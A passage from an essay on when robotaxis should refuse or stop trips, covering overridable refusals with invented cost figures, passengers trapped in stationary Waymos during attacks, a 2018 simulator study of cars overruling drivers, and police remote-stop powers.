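Accepting liability works for the U-turn because the passenger can put right most of what is likely to go wrong. He can pay the fine, or the repair bill if the car scrapes another one, but he can't put right a killing, and he may not have the money to compensate someone he injures. A passenger who plans an assault already risks prison, so promising to answer for the consequences adds little. The promise is also only between him and the company, so it can't take away his victim's right not to be attacked.

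Accepting a passenger's promise to take responsibility could even make the company more complicit. Suppose the car refuses a trip because the passenger threatened the person who lives at the address, and it tells him why. He presses a button to accept responsibility for whatever happens, and the car takes him there. The company now has a record that it suspected an attack, told him so and drove him anyway.

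### Whether an overridable refusal prevents anything

If passengers can override a refusal by pressing a button, the refusal won't stop a determined attacker. It may still stop a man who had forgotten about a court order, or unsettle someone who hadn't expected the car to detect anything.

Under the earlier invented figures for video flags, an override button can improve a refusal because it reduces the harm to innocent riders proportionally more than it reduces the number of attacks stopped. A firm refusal did 100 units of harm to an innocent rider and stopped one attack in ten, so it was worthwhile only if an attack was at least as bad as about 1.1 million needless questions. Suppose that 95 per cent of innocent riders press the button. The average harm to them falls to about six units, five for the lost rides and one for the annoyance. If 80 per cent of dangerous riders press it too, the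 refusal stops two attacks in 100 instead of ten, and the threshold falls to about 330,000.

The result depends on dangerous riders being more reluctant than innocent riders to press the button. If both groups press it equally often, the refusal stops only one attack in 200, the threshold rises to about 1.3 million, and the company would have done slightly better without the button.

A refusal that the passenger can override works much like a firmly worded question, and it suits the same weak suspicions. When passengers have named a victim and explained their plan, far fewer of those refused are innocent, so an override button would give up most of the protection to help far fewer innocent people. An employee who can hear both the threat and the passenger's explanation is a better judge of whether to lift the refusal.

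### Passengers who could not make the car move

The best-documented requests for an override have come from passengers under attack who wanted the car to drive away. In January 2026, a man crossing in front of a Waymo in San Francisco turned back towards the car, which was carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. According to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. They called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

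Sherman Watson had a worse ride that May. *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that a man grabbed the car's bumper, the car stayed where it was, and remote support declined to move it while two men smashed its windows and climbed on it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn. Waymo later refused to give him the video.

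Some passengers have wanted the opposite. Mike Johns was on his way to catch a flight when his Waymo drove in a circle eight times, and the support agent told him she had no way to control it, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, police followed Elliot Slade's Waymo after it drove through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 and sped up, as he told ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

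Waymo's remote staff can do less than passengers might expect. The company told Congress that they advise the car but don't drive it, and that the car can reject their advice. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of these advisers are on duty at any time. A separate American team that handles crashes and safety incidents can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance forward at 3 km/h, but as of February it had done so only in training. After a rider was trapped while a man outside pulled a knife, the engineer Philip Koopman told Gazetteer that remote operators aren't there to deal with threats to riders' personal safety. Waymo can send an employee to drive the car away, but the rider has to wait for them to arrive.

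The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven companies, including Waymo, and found that the role of remote staff varies among them. It described their safety practices as a patchwork.

Waymo is much more willing to stop a car than to make one move. Landymore reports that on 4 September 2026 it pulled over the car with the rifle in it before police arrived. But it would not move Fulop's or Watson's car when they asked. This default is sensible because a car that wrongly stays still usually does less harm than one that wrongly drives at a person, but it also lets anyone trap a passenger by standing in the road.

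### Driving away from an attacker

Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, a passenger can't make the car drive at somebody, even somebody who is attacking him. Their reason is that people near the machine can't consent to the risk. That reason is much weaker for an attacker, who created the danger and can end it by stepping aside. The rule still protects bystanders, such as the crowd around Fulop's car.

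The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine. A person may generally use proportionate force against an imminent attack, so a taxi driver who edged away from a man making death threats would probably be within his rights. He would have a much weaker case for accelerating at the two men who stopped a car in 2024 to demand a passenger's phone number. KQED reports that she recorded them standing in front of the car. A car that followed the self-defence standard would have to tell these incidents apart, which would again require judging people's intentions.

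An employee could make that judgement better than the software. She could watch the exterior cameras and, if the passenger was in real danger and nobody except the attacker was in the car's path, have the car reverse or creep forward. Even at 3 km/h the car could crush someone who fell in front of it, so she should reverse if she can. Passengers shouldn't have this power, because one might use it on a peaceful protester.

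Some passengers prefer a locked, stationary car to a human driver. When five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, he felt safe and thought a driver might have panicked or made things worse. The men gave up after about five minutes. But Fulop says he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changes its policy. Neither passenger could have known at the time whether the windows would hold.

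### Refusing at the kerb and stopping mid-trip

A passenger refused at the kerb can usually go back indoors, order another taxi or argue with support, but a passenger whose car stops mid-journey may be stuck beside a motorway at night. The same suspicion can therefore justify refusing to set off but not stopping on the way. If stopping is ten times as bad for an innocent passenger as a refusal at the kerb, and no more likely to prevent an attack, the odds that the suspicion is right must be ten times as high to justify it.

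A refusal at the kerb can be worse for somebody who is trying to escape. Suppose a woman gets into the car with her violent partner a few steps behind her, and the car won't leave because her sister's address is outside the service area. An override can't make the company serve that address, but she doesn't need to get there yet. The car should take her to a busy place a few streets away and sort out the destination there. It should do the same if the problem is an unpaid bill or a mistaken flag on her account.

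If the car detects a threat during the ride, it is too late to refuse the passenger at the kerb. If an employee has time to talk to the passenger, the car can drive towards a well-lit place with other people around while they speak, and let him out there if the employee upholds the refusal. Waymo has advised riders whose trip stops unexpectedly to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened. That is good advice after a breakdown, but a passenger the company has refused to take further should be free to leave.

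### A guardian angel in the simulator

*Designing a Guardian Angel*, a 2018 paper by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, tested how drivers feel about a car that overrules them. Twenty-four people from the engineering company Bosch and a German university each drove two routes in a simulator. On one route, a police car shot across a junction as the driver pulled out, and the car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the researchers asked drivers to take a photograph and write a message on their phones, so that they would miss a turning. The car braked hard at the last moment and made the turn for them. When the car took over, half the participants heard only beeps, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

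All but one participant wanted the emergency function in their own car. Opinions about the turning were mixed, and some participants had resisted it by steering, braking or accelerating. Participants generally preferred the spoken explanation, although one who thought he'd had the emergency under control told the car it was lying.

The researchers also asked about trust and control in general terms. This time only eight people were willing to hand control to the car in critical situations, ten were undecided or said it depended, and six preferred to drive without automation. People may accept an override more readily when they have just seen it work than when they have to imagine it. Fourteen said they would stop using the system if it behaved erratically and lost their trust.

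The study was small, most participants liked technology, and the car never made a mistake. It always took the driver where he wanted to go, so even people who wanted the emergency function might object to a car that refused their destination. But the difference between the two functions suggests that people want a stronger reason for an override than convenience. The preference for spoken explanations is also relevant to a robotaxi that stops, since its passenger will want to know why.

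### Police stops by remote command

Police can already stop a robotaxi with lights and sirens or direct it with hand signals. In January 2019, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, reached a junction where the power had failed, waited, and drove on when an officer waved it through, according to Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019). These methods require an officer at the scene, whereas a remote command could let an officer stop a car he had never seen.

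Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* quotes a RAND report, written for the American government, on how police might use such control. In one scenario, an officer orders an empty car away from an emergency. In another, an officer with "appropriate judicial clearances" requests the identities of a car's occupants and a record of where it has been. The journalist Will Oremus, quoted by Slashdot, asks whether an officer should also be able to stop a car because he suspects its passenger of a crime, and whether the passenger could override him.

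There are good arguments for letting the police stop a car remotely. A remote stop could prevent a chase, and the car could choose a safe place to pull over. In the spoken threat case, it could keep the passenger away from his intended victim until officers arrived. General Motors' OnStar has offered something similar since 2009. When an owner reports a car stolen, the company can slow it at the request of the police. But a robotaxi's owner is its operator, so a rule based on the owner's consent would give the passenger no say.

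In *Automated Seizures* (2019), the law professor Elizabeth Joh considers what will happen when police stops become remote and automated. She notes that a traffic stop is the most common contact most American adults have with the police. Each stop now takes an officer's time and puts the officer in some danger, which limits how many stops an officer makes. A remote command would take almost no time and put officers in almost no danger, and police could send it to every car in a district while they looked for one suspect.

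American constitutional law would limit this. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that police may not stop cars at random without suspicion, and in 2000 that they may not set up roadblocks mainly to detect ordinary crime. In 2007 it held that a passenger, like the driver, can challenge an unlawful stop. But she can do so only afterwards. *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the law on traffic stops as in "near-constant flux".

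Recent rules for robotaxis are mostly about cars that get in the way. WRKO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards with the same aim. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell an operator to clear an area, and the operator must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The company still controls the cars, so police don't need a way to control them directly.

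Having an operator's staff handle police requests is safer than giving every police force direct access to the cars. Techdirt warns that police access would also create a target for hackers. In 2015, two security researchers showed the danger by taking control of a Jeep over the internet and cutting its power on a highway with a journalist at the wheel. Hackers could also attack the operator's systems, and an impostor could phone claiming to be a detective, so staff would have to check who was calling.

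Real officers can misuse the power too. American police have used official databases to look up former partners, and an officer who could locate and stop robotaxis might use that ability to stalk someone, even someone with a restraining order against him. An operator should therefore require the officer's name, a reason and, except in an emergency, a court order before it stops a passenger's car for the police. It should also keep a record that the passenger can see later. The passenger shouldn't be able to cancel a genuine stop, but should be able to reach an employee who can confirm that the police are real, or tell them if someone in the car is dying.
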